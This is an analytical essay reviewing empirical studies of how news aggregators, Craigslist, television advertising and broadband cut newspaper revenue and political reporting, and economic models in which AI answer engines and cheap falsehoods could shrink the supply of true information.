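Publishers' older complaint is that Google uses their headlines and opening sentences to keep readers on its own pages. Economists could test this using Google News, which collects links and short extracts from thousands of outlets, because some or all of the news disappeared from it on several occasions.

An aggregator can both take visits from a newspaper's site and send it new ones. Some people scan the aggregator's headlines instead of visiting the newspaper's home page (the substitution effect), while others follow a link to an article they would never have found (the expansion effect). If a newspaper would have *D* visits a day without the aggregator, loses a share *s* of those visits and gains *E* new ones, it ends up with *D*(1 − *s*) + *E*. Its traffic grows whenever *E* is greater than *sD*. A newspaper with 10,000 direct visits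 that loses 15% of them needs 1,500 new ones to make up the loss, while a little-known site with 500 direct visits needs only 75 at the same rate. Small outlets should therefore gain more easily than famous ones.

In *News Aggregators and Competition among Newspapers on the Internet* (2016), Doh-Shin Jeon and Nikrooz Nasr model how aggregators affect the quality of news. Newspapers in the model cover many issues and decide how much to spend on each. An aggregator lets people read the best article on each issue instead of relying on one newspaper for everything. A newspaper then gains little by matching a rival's strong coverage and more by being the best on another issue, so newspapers specialise. Jeon and Nasr conclude that quality is likely to rise but that newspapers' profits could rise or fall, since each newspaper still loses some visits to its home page.

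In *Content aggregation by platforms* (2017), Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker used a contract dispute between Google and the Associated Press, the American news agency, to see which effect is larger. Google had hosted full AP articles on its own pages. At the end of 2009 it stopped adding new ones for about seven weeks, while Yahoo News kept them. After the articles disappeared, visits from Google News to other news sites fell by roughly a quarter relative to visits from Yahoo News. It seems that reading an AP story had led people to look for more on the subject. But the data cover only what people did after visiting an aggregator, and so exclude anyone who gave up on Google News and went straight to a newspaper's site. The study therefore cannot measure the whole substitution effect.

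Spain provided a more complete test when Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News in December 2014 because a new law required aggregators to pay publishers. In *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (2020), Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil compared the change in visits to Spanish news sites with the change at sites unaffected by the closure. They estimated that Spanish outlets lost between 8% and 14% of their daily visits, with larger losses at smaller outlets. In Germany, where publishers could choose whether Google News showed extracts from their articles, Axel Springer's sites lost about 8% of their visits after the publisher opted out.

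Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal looked at individual readers instead, in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (2021). Using browsing records, they matched people who had used Google News in Spain with similar people who had not, and followed both groups through its closure. Former users read about 20% less news in total, counting their visits to Google News itself, and viewed about 10% fewer pages on publishers' sites. Small publishers lost traffic, while large publishers' overall traffic did not change significantly. Former users replaced some of the lost reading by going directly to their favourite sites, but they read less breaking news and less about subjects those sites covered poorly.

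The two Spanish results are hard to reconcile, although they look similar. Calzada and Gil measured visits by all readers, while Athey and colleagues measured page views by people who had used Google News. If those people made up a fifth of all readers, a 10% fall among them would reduce a publisher's total by only 2%. Part of the difference may come from counting visits rather than pages, since someone who arrives from an aggregator often reads one article and leaves. Small outlets may also have more weight in Calzada and Gil's average. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, and 8% to 14% is probably too high for the country's news traffic as a whole.

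These studies also deal mostly with the copying of a headline and a sentence or two. For *Attention Allocation in Information-Rich Environments* (2016), Chrysanthos Dellarocas and colleagues varied the length of the extracts in a Swiss news app. Readers were less likely to open the full article when the extract was longer. But when the app showed several outlets' versions of the same story together, the one with the longer extract got more of the clicks. Each publisher therefore has a reason to let the aggregator show more of its work, even if publishers as a group would gain by showing less. AI summaries give readers much more than any of these extracts, and other researchers have tested them.

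### Better advertising or copied news

Google and Facebook would probably have won most of the advertising market even if they had never shown any news. Someone who types "family car lease" into a search engine is shopping for a car, and the carmaker pays only if that person clicks on its ad. A newspaper could sell the same carmaker a page that reached 200,000 households, but most of them were not looking for a car, and there was no way to count how many people noticed the ad. Facebook let a bakery spend $50 on ads shown to people who lived nearby, an amount that would not have bought much space in a daily paper.

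Google has tried to measure directly how much it earns from news. For about two and a half months from November 2024, it removed results from European news publishers for 1% of its users in eight EU countries. It reported in 2025 that these users searched 0.8% less and that its advertising revenue from them did not change. People looking for news mostly do not make searches that advertisers pay for, and newspapers have a similar problem attracting advertisers to their own news pages.

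Publishers reasonably reply that news gives people a reason to open a search engine or a social network several times a day, and that those habits bring in money later, when the same people look for a hotel. A ten-week experiment that removes news for only a few users cannot test how the habit formed. Publishers can also point to a 2010 survey by the research firm Outsell, in which 44% of Google News users said they scanned headlines without clicking through to newspapers' sites. That survey is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of those people, and perhaps many, judging by the Spanish studies, would not have visited a newspaper's site anyway.

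In *Paying for News* (2023), Patrick Holder, Haaris Mateen, Anya Schiffrin and Haris Tabakovic estimate that Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, owe American publishers between $11.9 billion and $13.9 billion a year. Their estimate depends on how much of the value of search they attribute to news and on their assumption that a fair bargain would split the joint gains equally. It could be roughly right even if the result of Google's experiment is too, because the experiment measured what Google would lose without news, not what publishers should get for their part in a joint product. But even the higher figure is only about a third of what newspapers lost in annual advertising revenue.

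In August 2024 a different federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine. Some of Google's advertising income came from those deals rather than from a better product, but a stronger rival search engine would also have competed for newspapers' advertisers.

Google News was closed in Spain for more than seven years, until it reopened in 2022. Calzada and Gil found signs that the closure reduced Spanish outlets' advertising revenue as well as their visits. If copying had been the main cause of publishers' lost advertising revenue, the closure should have brought some of the money back.

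## What lost revenue did to the supply of reporting

The argument's third premise, that publishers with less income produce less credible content, is not automatically true. According to Varian, editorial work took only 14% of newspapers' revenue, so an owner who lost advertising could have kept the reporters and accepted lower profits or made cuts elsewhere.

The average American newspaper employed 39 journalists in 2001 and 23.5 in 2015, according to *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues* (Angelucci and Cagé, 2017). But Angelucci and Cagé point out that lost advertising is only one possible cause of the decline. Readers may have lost interest in newspapers, which would have reduced both advertising and hiring, or the internet may have let fewer journalists do the same work. To isolate the effect of lost advertising, economists look for events that took advertising from some newspapers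 but not others and changed little else.

### Craigslist as a natural experiment

Craigslist opened in San Francisco in 1995 and began adding local sites elsewhere in 2000. It had 115 by 2005 and 331 by 2008. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025) uses this slow spread across US counties between 1995 and 2009 to compare newspapers that faced a local Craigslist site with those that did not.

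Craigslist helps isolate the effect of lost revenue because it took classified revenue from newspapers but carried no news or display advertising itself. It also made little effort to maximise profit, so it had no obvious reason to pick towns with weak newspapers. In their 2021 draft, Djourelova and colleagues found that it went first to counties with more people and better internet access. After they controlled for both, its arrival date was unrelated to the local paper's circulation or staffing.

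They also compared newspapers that relied on classified advertising with newspapers that relied on it less. They treated a paper as reliant if it employed a manager for classified ads in 2000. (Such papers gave about 35% more pages to classifieds than similar papers without one.) In simplified form, their main equation is

*Y* = *βC* + *γ*(*C* × *M*) + controls

*Y* is an outcome, such as the number of jobs at a newspaper. *C* is 1 once Craigslist has arrived in the paper's county and 0 before, and *M* is 1 if the paper had a classified manager. *β* is the change at papers without a classified manager, and *γ* is the extra change at papers with one. The controls remove permanent differences between newspapers, along with trends that affected all of them.

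For jobs, *β* is about 0.3, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and *γ* is −3.0. Papers without a classified manager hardly changed, while reliant papers lost about three jobs relative to them, or 14% of the average of 21 jobs. Averaged over all papers, the loss was 6%. The general spread of the internet cannot easily explain the gap, because both groups of papers went through it.

The job counts come from an industry yearbook that covers more than 1,500 daily papers. Its categories are managers, editors and production staff, so it probably leaves out most ordinary reporters. The 14% is therefore an estimate of cuts to those jobs, and the loss of reporters could have been larger or smaller.

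### What the newspapers cut

Craigslist's arrival had no measurable effect on the number of newspapers in a county or the number of pages they printed, but papers reliant on classified ads lost about 9% of their news executives and editors. They lost about a quarter of the editors whose job titles mentioned politics, government or city news, while the number of sports and entertainment editors did not change significantly.

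Martin told Stanford's business school that he had not expected the cuts to be so concentrated in political reporting (Butts, 2025, *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*). Local politics costs more to cover than sport and attracts fewer readers. Many people had read about it only because it came in the same paper as things they cared about more.

Political coverage also fell, though by how much is unclear. Djourelova and colleagues searched the archives of more than 800 newspapers for the names of their states' members of Congress and candidates. In their 2021 draft, they reported a fall of about 30% at reliant papers and no fall in mentions of national party leaders. They explained the difference by saying that papers could take national stories from news agencies but had to report on the local representative themselves. Butts's account of the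 published study gives an average fall of 12% for congressional candidates and similar falls for national politicians. The two percentages may describe different groups of papers, but the change in the national result makes the news-agency explanation less convincing. In a separate analysis of two million articles, political topics became less common at reliant papers, while sport, crime and traffic accidents did not.

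Circulation per head fell by about 4% at the reliant papers. Djourelova and colleagues used surveys from before Craigslist's main expansion to work out which kinds of people read the general news and which read the classifieds. The later fall in readership came from the kinds of people who read the news. They do not seem to have switched to national papers, television, radio or news websites. This suggests that readers left because coverage was thinner, rather than because they no longer needed the paper to find a flat. Losing them would have reduced the papers' income again.

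Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu studied how the loss affected the rest of a newspaper's business in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2014). A newspaper with many advertisers has a reason to keep subscriptions cheap, because each extra reader makes its advertising space more valuable. When advertisers leave, an extra reader brings in less money, so the paper has less reason to discount subscriptions. At papers with classified managers, classified rates fell by 20.7%, subscription prices rose by 3.3%, circulation fell by 4.4% and display ad rates fell by 3.1%, according to Seamans in *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*.

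Djourelova and colleagues had more complete data and found no significant rise in subscription prices, so that result is doubtful. The two studies' estimates for circulation are almost identical.

Other people benefited from Craigslist. Seamans and Zhu estimate that it saved classified advertisers $5.0 billion between 2000 and 2007, and Kroft and Pope (2012) found that it reduced the share of rental homes that were empty.

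### Voting without local political news

Djourelova and colleagues also studied split-ticket voting, in which people support different parties for different offices. They measured it as the gap between a county's Republican vote share for president and its share for the House or Senate. The gap averaged 11 percentage points. In counties with papers that relied heavily on classified ads, it shrank by about 1.4 points, or 13%, after Craigslist arrived. With less news about local candidates, more people seem to have voted by party label. The study found no clear effect on turnout.

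Ideologically extreme candidates also did better. They became about 7 percentage points more likely to reach the general election for a House seat, and their share of the vote rose by 5 to 6 points. "Extreme" here means anyone outside the middle half of the 2000 House candidates, judged by who gave them money, and about three-quarters of the contests in the data had at least one such candidate. Because the definition is so broad, the result is evidence of a drift away from the centre but not of a surge of radicals.

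*Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (Darr, Hitt and Dunaway, 2018) also found less split-ticket voting after newspapers closed. *Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson) found the same after television reached American towns in the 1940s and 1950s, when newspapers lost readers and advertising and cut coverage, especially of local news. The reason is less settled. Darr and colleagues think voters relied more on party labels without knowing less about politics, whereas Djourelova and colleagues think voters had less information about the candidates.

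### Television advertising in France

In 1967 the French government announced that it would allow advertising on public television. National newspapers sold much of their advertising space to consumer brands, which also wanted to advertise on television, while local papers depended more on classifieds and local shops. Angelucci and Cagé therefore compared national and local dailies from 1960 to 1974. Television showed only a few minutes of advertising a day and its programmes did not noticeably improve, so readers had no new reason to give up their newspaper.

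National papers' advertising revenue fell by 24% relative to local papers', and the number of journalists they employed fell by 21%, but the space they gave to news did not change.

In France, the price of a subscription fell by 11%, whereas Seamans and Zhu found a rise in the United States. Angelucci and Cagé explain the French result with a model in which a newspaper can attract readers with more journalism or a lower price. When advertisers pay less for each reader, the paper saves money by employing fewer journalists. Readers who want serious reporting then lose interest, and the remaining customers care more about price, so the paper charges them less. Total sales in France held steady, but the readership appears to have become less educated and less affluent.

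### Broadband in Norway

Norwegian newspapers also cut their staff, but gave a larger share of their coverage to politics. Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2023), in *How the Internet Changed the Market for Print Media*, studied a public programme that brought broadband to different municipalities at different times between 2000 and 2010. They used the date broadband became available to predict how many households would subscribe, rather than simply comparing subscribers with non-subscribers, who may already have had different tastes in news.

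A move from no broadband to universal use would cut newspapers' income from readers and advertisers by an estimated 28%. About 62% of households used broadband by 2010, which implies an actual loss of about 17%. The same move to universal use would cut total hours worked at newspapers by almost half and journalists' hours by 38%, though the figure for journalists is imprecise. Costs would fall by about as much as revenue, with no measurable change in profits. None of the newspapers in the study closed. Readers moved from print to the web, often to the same newspapers' free sites, and total readership did not fall significantly.

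Newspapers devoted a smaller share of their coverage to sport and entertainment and a larger share to politics and business. Bhuller and colleagues suggest that newspapers moved away from subjects that websites covered quickly and for free, and toward those that were harder to copy. Print readers were also getting older and may have wanted more politics. However, the study measured shares, and newspapers were getting thinner and being produced in fewer hours. They could have printed less political reporting than before even as its share grew.

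American papers that relied on classifieds lost income to Craigslist, but Craigslist did not compete for their readers by offering content such as football results. The papers could therefore keep their popular pages and cut the expensive ones. In Norway, broadband also brought rivals for the popular pages. Norway is the closer precedent for answer engines in that they also compete for readers, but an answer engine can summarise a council story as easily as a match report.

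Norway's local papers lost almost no circulation to broadband. Most dominated their own towns, and many received public subsidies. National papers took most of the losses, so the study cannot show how a local newsroom copes with a large fall in income.

### The price of a closed newspaper

When a newspaper closes, local governments may pay more to borrow. American cities and counties raise money by selling bonds, and investors ask for a higher return if they think a government is wasteful or hard to assess. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, found that the yield on new bonds rose by 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) after a closure. The rise was 10.6 basis points for bonds repaid from a single project's income, which are easier to misuse.

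The study's best-known figure is an extra cost of $650,000 per bond issue. That figure is based on a rise of ten basis points on an average issue of $65 million over ten years. The same calculation gives about $360,000 with the study's main estimate of 5.5 basis points.

A declining town could lose both its newspaper and its good credit without one causing the other. Gao and colleagues therefore compared each county that lost a paper with a neighbouring county of similar population with its own newspaper, and still found a difference of 7.3 basis points. Closures had no significant effect in counties with many other newspapers. After a closure, county governments also hired more people and ran larger deficits, as one would expect if fewer people were watching them.

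They also used the arrival of Craigslist to test the link, but this evidence is weaker. They found that its arrival raised the probability of a closure by about ten percentage points, while Djourelova and colleagues found no effect on the number of newspapers. The test also assumes that Craigslist affected borrowing costs only by closing newspapers. If it also reduced political coverage at the newspapers that stayed open, the test counts some of the effect of that reduction as an effect of closures. The comparison between neighbouring counties does not depend on that assumption.

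### Fewer reporters and more falsehood

None of these studies checked whether the stories that newspapers printed were true.

| Study | Quantity | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Djourelova and colleagues | Jobs, pages, number of papers | Mentions of politicians, topics | Not measured |
| Seamans and Zhu | Circulation, prices | How much papers differed from each other | Not measured |
| Angelucci and Cagé | Journalists, space for news | Not measured | Not measured |
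| Bhuller and colleagues | Hours worked, pages | Share of each topic | Not measured |
| Gao and colleagues | Closures | Not measured | Not measured |

Angelucci and Cagé reasonably treat newsroom size as a sign of quality, since more journalists can cover more subjects and check more facts. But a paper that drops its city hall reporter may print nothing about city hall, or repeat what the mayor's press office sends out, without printing anything false. Lost revenue did reduce the amount of local political reporting in the United States, because someone has to be paid to check credible content and newspapers employed fewer people to do it. There is no comparable evidence that newspapers made more errors as their income fell. Researchers could look for it by sending old and new stories to the people quoted in them and asking what was wrong.

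Some of the lost reporting also duplicated other coverage. When ten papers each sent someone to the same press conference, the public lost little if five of them stopped. Newspapers' staff numbers leave out reporters who found work elsewhere. Non-profit outlets such as ProPublica and the Texas Tribune, which covers state government, employ reporters to do work that newspapers once funded with advertising.

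The Pew Research Center counted 1,592 reporters covering state governments in 2014 and 1,761 in 2022. The number working for non-profit outlets rose from 92 to 353. But the number who covered a state capitol full time fell from 904 to 850, so part of the increase came from people who also had other work.

Gao and colleagues found less sign of replacement at the local level. After newspapers closed, local governments' borrowing costs rose about as much in states with high internet use as in states with low use. If websites had taken over the job of watching local governments, the rise should have been smaller where more people used the internet. A non-profit newsroom in the state capital can cover the legislature for everyone in the state, but it would need a reporter in each county to know what the county board had borrowed money for.

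## A model of how AI could shrink the supply of true information

The studies of Craigslist, French television and Norwegian broadband measured what newspapers did after they lost income. They cannot show what happens when a technology also makes false information cheaper to produce, or whether the damage grows in proportion to the lost income or faster. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet address both questions with a mathematical model that describes search engines, social networks and AI in the same terms.

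### The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox

The model extends the 1980 paradox about financial markets. Suppose an investor spends $10,000 to learn that a mining company has struck copper, then buys its shares. If the price immediately rises to reflect the discovery, everyone who looks at the price learns what she knows, and she makes no profit to cover the $10,000. Nobody would then pay to investigate, and the price would no longer reflect such discoveries. But if nobody investigates, the first person who does can make a large profit, so that situation cannot last either.

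Grossman and Stiglitz's solution was that prices are noisy. People also sell shares to pay for a house or a divorce, so other investors cannot tell whether a price moved because somebody knew something. The investigator therefore keeps part of her advantage, and investors keep collecting information until the advantage is worth only what the information costs. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) proves that research can pay even without such noise if investors take larger risks as they grow richer. In both cases, research pays because the price reveals only part of what the investigator knows.

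Publishers earn money from visits rather than from trading on what they know, so in the model AI can weaken their incentive to produce information in two ways. Information may spread so efficiently that being first is worth little, as in the paradox, or readers may get it without visiting the publisher.

### Four quantities

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet describe the effects of technology with four numbers.

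| | Meaning | Platforms | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | Diversion share: the part of readers' information-seeking time spent with intermediaries | Raise it | Raises it further |
| γ | How efficiently people process and pass on information | Raise it | Raises it further |
| θ | Cost of producing a false item, relative to a true one | No direct effect | Lowers it |
| ω | Share of readers who can tell true from false | No direct effect | Probably lowers it |

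The history of news is a precedent for the first two rows only. Search engines and social networks took readers' time and spread information faster, but they did not write articles. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think platforms indirectly made lying easier by obscuring who was responsible for a story and by rewarding whatever made people angry. They expect AI to have a much larger effect.

They are confident that AI lowers θ but less sure how it affects ω, because producers of lies can use AI to disguise them and readers can use it to check claims. They call this contest the "drone war effect" and assume, without measuring it, that the producers are ahead.

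λ covers only part of what happened to newspapers. The model fixes a newspaper's income per minute of reading, so the newspaper can lose revenue only when people spend less time reading it. But Craigslist took classified revenue without taking readers, and tracking let carmakers advertise to the same readers for less on a puzzle site. Neither loss is a rise in λ as the equations define it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet blur this distinction in their conclusion by describing λ as intermediaries' share of advertising revenue.

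### The supply of information when nobody lies

The simplest version has a large number of identical producers, all of them honest. Readers pay nothing, and advertisers pay producers in proportion to the time readers spend with them. In each period the amount of new information is

*I* = [(1 − λ)(ωv_I + (1 − ω)v_U) / *c*]^(1/(ε − σ))

The symbols not yet explained are these:

- v_I and v_U are the values that readers who can and cannot detect lies place on new information, measured by the time they will give it.
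- *c* is the general level of production costs.
- σ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly reading time responds to new content. At 0.5, twice as much content attracts 41% more time.
- ε, above 1, is how steeply costs rise with output. At 1.5, producing twice as much costs 2.8 times as much.

Producers expand until the income from one more unit of information equals its cost. That income is (1 − λ)(ωv_I + (1 − ω)v_U) × *I*^(σ − 1), which falls as total output grows because all producers compete for the same reader time. The cost is *c* × *I*^(ε − 1), which rises with output. Setting the two equal and solving for *I* gives the formula. If ε − σ equals 1, a 25% fall in the time readers spend with producers reduces new information by 25%.

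That is only the immediate effect, because new information adds to a stock, *Q*, and old information goes out of date at a rate δ. The size of the stock affects both the value and the cost of new information. When people know very little about a subject, a new fact is hard to find and hard to use. As the stock grows, research gets easier and each finding helps explain the others. Eventually the easy discoveries run out and people need new ones less. The ratio of value to cost therefore rises at first and then falls as the stock grows.

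### A tipping point

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet draw their diagrams with ε = 1.5, σ = 0.5, δ = 0.75 and a value-to-cost ratio of *Q*³e^(−0.6*Q*). The stock stops changing when new information exactly replaces what has gone out of date:

(1 − λ)*Q*³e^(−0.6*Q*) = 0.75*Q*

For small values of λ, this equation has three solutions. The smallest is zero, the middle one is a tipping point below which the stock shrinks to zero, and the largest is the level where the stock settles if it starts above the tipping point.

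| λ | Stable stock | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.18 | 1.53 |
| 0.4 | 4.98 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.17 |
| 0.51 | None above zero | None |

Doubling λ from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the stock by a fifth. The next rise of 0.1 cuts it by another 30%, and just above 0.501 the stable stock disappears, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call an information collapse. As λ approaches that value, earlier declines are a poor guide to how large the next one will be.

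The decline is also hard to reverse. If λ stayed at 0.55 until the stock had fallen to 1, the stock would not recover even if λ returned to 0.2, because 1 is below the tipping point of 1.53 and producers would have too little to build on.

These numbers illustrate how tipping can happen but are not estimates. Nobody measured the 0.2, the units of information are arbitrary, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose the curve for its shape. The zero outcome also depends on their assumption that the value-to-cost ratio falls to zero as the stock does, since "one cannot simply produce information without any knowledge." With a constant ratio and the same ε and σ, the stock would shrink in proportion to 1 − λ and vanish only if readers stopped visiting producers entirely. Whether reporting can tip thus depends largely on how hard it is to start again from very little. Some reporting needs little existing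 information to restart, since a reporter who moves to a town without a newspaper can still attend the council meeting.

American newspapers have been through a larger shock than the one that causes collapse in this example. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.501 cuts producers' income from a given amount of content by 38%. Newspapers' combined revenue from readers and advertisers fell by about 64% between 2005 and 2022. They cut their newsrooms severely, but many kept reporting. The comparison is rough because part of the fall in revenue came from papers publishing less, but it suggests that the example collapses too easily or that income missing from the model kept newspapers going.

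For now, mistakes by AI systems help keep λ down, because people who do not fully trust an answer still open the source. Li agrees with Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet that this effect will weaken as AI becomes more accurate. A more accurate answer engine can therefore do more damage to the sources it relies on.

### Whether faster transmission makes up for lost visits

AI also raises γ, which has two opposing effects on producers. It lowers their costs, since a reporter can search thousands of pages of records in an afternoon, but it also reduces the reward for being first, since everyone can have the story within minutes. New information could therefore become more or less plentiful.

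Readers benefit from γ directly because they can find and use more of what exists. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet measure this benefit as γ*Q*, and compare *Q* to a pie and γ to the share of it that each person can reach. AI enlarges everyone's share at once, and people praise the technology, but the pie then slowly shrinks. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet sketch a case in which readers end up with less than they started with, though they say the opposite is also possible.

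The opposite happens in their own numerical example. When γ rises from 1 to 1.4 and λ stays at 0.2, the stock falls from 6.18 to 5.21, but usable information rises from 6.18 to 7.29. If λ doubles to 0.4 at the same time, usable information is 6.35, still slightly more than at the start.

Li mainly asked for a threshold that separates the cases in which AI helps from those in which it harms. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet do not state one, but it can be derived from their example. With the example's numbers, usable information depends only on the product (1 − λ)γ. If readers' time with producers (1 − λ) falls from 0.8 to 0.6, γ has to rise by at least a third for readers to break even. Raising γ to 1.4 also moves the point of collapse from a λ of 0.50 to 0.64. Other cost curves would give different rules, and there are no measurements of γ to use in any of them.

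Speed may also cause harms that a single number cannot represent. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which an AI system that pools people's information can fail to reliably improve learning if it updates too quickly. In the model, systems trained on local or specialised data did better than one global system.

### When lies are cheap

In the full version, producers can publish lies as well. A true item attracts every reader, while a lie attracts only those who cannot recognise it but costs less to make. If both groups of readers value new information equally, the share of lies in new content is

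*P* = 1 − [ωθ / ((1 − ω)(1 − θ))]^(1/(1 − σ))

whenever the fraction in square brackets is below 1. Otherwise nobody lies. That condition reduces to a simple rule: lies appear when ω + θ is less than 1.

Suppose half of readers can detect lies, a lie costs half as much as the truth, and σ is 0.5. The fraction is then exactly 1 and *P* is zero. If a lie costs 0.4 times as much as the truth, the fraction is 0.4/0.6, its square is 0.44, and 56% of new content is false. If a lie costs 0.3 times as much, 82% is false. Raising the share of readers who can detect lies from 50% to 60% would bring the false share back to zero at a cost of 0.4, but not at 0.3.

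The diversion share does not appear in this formula because, in the model, an answer engine that takes visits reduces true and false content in the same proportion. It therefore lowers the amount of credible content without changing its share. Cheaper lies change both the amount and the share. In the example with *P* at 56%, producers publish 53% more content than before from the same starting stock, but 32% less true content, because readers who cannot recognise lies spend time and income on them.

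Lost visits and cheap imitations, the two halves of the argument's fourth premise, can therefore do more damage together than separately. The table applies the full model to the earlier example, with σ and ε unchanged and half of readers able to detect lies.

| Change | Stock of true information | Usable by readers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (λ = 0.2, γ = 1, θ = 0.5) | 6.18 | 6.18 |
| More diversion (λ = 0.4) | 4.98 | 4.98 |
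| Cheaper lies (θ = 0.4) | 4.42 | 4.42 |
| More diversion and cheaper lies | 0 | 0 |
| Both, with faster transmission (γ = 1.4) | 3.37 | 4.72 |

Either change alone leaves at least 70% of the stock in place, but the two together destroy it unless transmission also improves. With lies at 0.4, collapse begins at a λ of about 0.27 instead of 0.50. If anything like this holds outside the model, the fact that newspapers survived the last two decades is weak evidence that they could survive a similar loss of readers now.

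But the formula probably exaggerates how fast lies take over. At a relative cost of 0.1, a high estimate for machine-written text, 99% of new content would be false unless well over half of readers could detect lies. That may happen to what is published on parts of the web, but it is much less plausible for what people read. In the model, readers who cannot detect lies divide their time according to how much each producer publishes, regardless of which ones have been accurate before.

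In this version, lies disappear when true information runs out, because the assumptions about value and cost apply to both. This is also odd, because fabricators can manage without a stock of knowledge to work from, though reporters may well need one.

### Publishers with other ways to earn

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet leave out reputation by assuming that what a producer publishes today doesn't affect its later profits. They acknowledge that dropping this assumption could matter a great deal, since a newspaper with a reputation to protect has a reason to be honest even when a false story would cost less to produce.

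They also leave out subscriptions, citing a broad consensus on the limits of that business. This is a serious omission for newspapers, because readers' payments held steady in cash terms while advertising revenue collapsed. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) models producers who charge for their content and can change what they cover. In the model, unreliable AI has no effect on producers. Moderately reliable AI draws no readers away, but producers have to lower their prices because readers now have a free alternative. A publisher could therefore lose money to AI even if its visitor numbers stayed the same.

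In Liu and Zhu's model, once AI is reliable enough, readers who were only loosely interested in a producer's approach leave. The producer then gives more of its limited space to what its remaining readers care about and less to information useful to everyone. In their example of a new plant-based food, the producer would write less about the food's nutrition and safety and more about whether it suits a sustainable way of life. They predict a decline in general-purpose reporting, though not a collapse.

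Publishers can also shut AI companies out. *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models publishers who can keep their pages open and earn money from search visits, or close them and earn money from subscriptions or licences. Closing has a fixed cost. Suppose the best publisher would earn $100 from its full search traffic if it stayed open, or $50 if it closed ($60 from subscriptions and licences minus a $10 fixed cost). It closes once AI answers replace more than half of its search visits. A publisher half as good would earn $50 open or $20 closed ($30 minus the same $10), so it stays open until it has lost 60% of its visits. The worst publishers would never earn more by closing, so they stay open.

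The open web therefore loses its best material first. Peyronnet also finds a threshold beyond which the stock of open pages shrinks to zero. This differs from the collapse that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet describe, because publishers who have closed their pages may still be reporting for people who pay. The public would lose free access to credible content, and AI companies would lose a source.

AI companies make no decisions in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's equations, so they cannot choose to pay a publisher or send it more visitors. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest in a footnote that a monopolist would limit what it took from producers so that it could take more later, while competing firms might not. Peyronnet proves a version of this, in which a single answer engine that plans for the long run stays below the threshold, although a short-sighted one may cross it. Under certain conditions,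 the amount that engines take approaches the threshold as the number of competitors grows, because each engine gets the full benefit of a more complete answer but shares the damage to the sources with the others.

Each producer in the model is also too small to affect the total. That describes a food blog but not the *New York Times*, which can sue, block crawlers or negotiate. Each producer's information is distinct, so the model leaves out duplicated coverage, which the public can lose with little harm.

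### Li's other objections and the later essay

Li also faults the paper for lacking a realistic calibration, which leaves readers "unsure how large the effects might be or which channels matter most." Even rough values for the four quantities would show whether a plausible policy could restore the all-truthful outcome. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet accept that these values need measuring and list this as future research.

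Li also wants the comparison between news and science to allow for how quickly each goes out of date. In the example, halving the rate at which information goes out of date moves the point of collapse from a λ of 0.50 to 0.75. A reference work on anatomy could withstand a loss of visits that would ruin a newspaper, even if both relied on advertising.

Li would also let readers choose whether to pay for checking a claim, instead of fixing the share who can detect lies. AI could then make people better informed by making checks cheaper, or worse informed by making them unreliable. Li suggests giving outlets that verify their work more visits and clearer attribution, and imposing higher penalties for deception on outlets that do not.

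Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet developed the argument in *Information in the Age of AI*, an essay for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025). The three possible outcomes it describes are truth only, a mixture of truth and lies, and collapse. In Ethosfera's interview about the essay, *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, Stiglitz said society was in the mixture, with "lots of good information, but also a lot of garbage." Ventura-Bolet worried that society was moving towards lies only. Under the earlier formula, the share of lies reaches 100% only if lies cost nothing or nobody can detect them, but it gets close to 100% well before either condition is met.

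### A collapse that begins with readers

A better-known model produces a similar result without including publishers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to understand bonds and shares and know how much risk she can afford. People usually learn both together, and a little of what they learn becomes available to everyone else, as when a programmer fixes a rare fault and writes up the solution.

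AI that gives accurate personal advice removes much of the reason to learn. People may make better decisions today, but they add less to the shared stock of general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge, so in their model even perfect advice is useless if that stock runs out.

In the model, collapse can become self-reinforcing if a 1% fall in the reward for learning cuts people's effort by more than 4%. A community then needs a minimum stock of knowledge to recover, and AI beyond a certain accuracy makes collapse unavoidable. If effort is less sensitive to reward, more accurate AI still reduces the stock of knowledge but does not cause a self-reinforcing collapse.

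The two models support different remedies. If publishers stop producing because they lose income, payments from AI companies can help. If readers stop learning, paying publishers does not give readers a reason to start again. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a policy derived from the Acemoglu model, with a moratorium on AI that gives personal advice followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The models also differ on the effects of sharing information. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better pooling of what people have learned always helps, because it makes further learning more worthwhile. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, faster transmission of information can discourage the people who produce it for a living.

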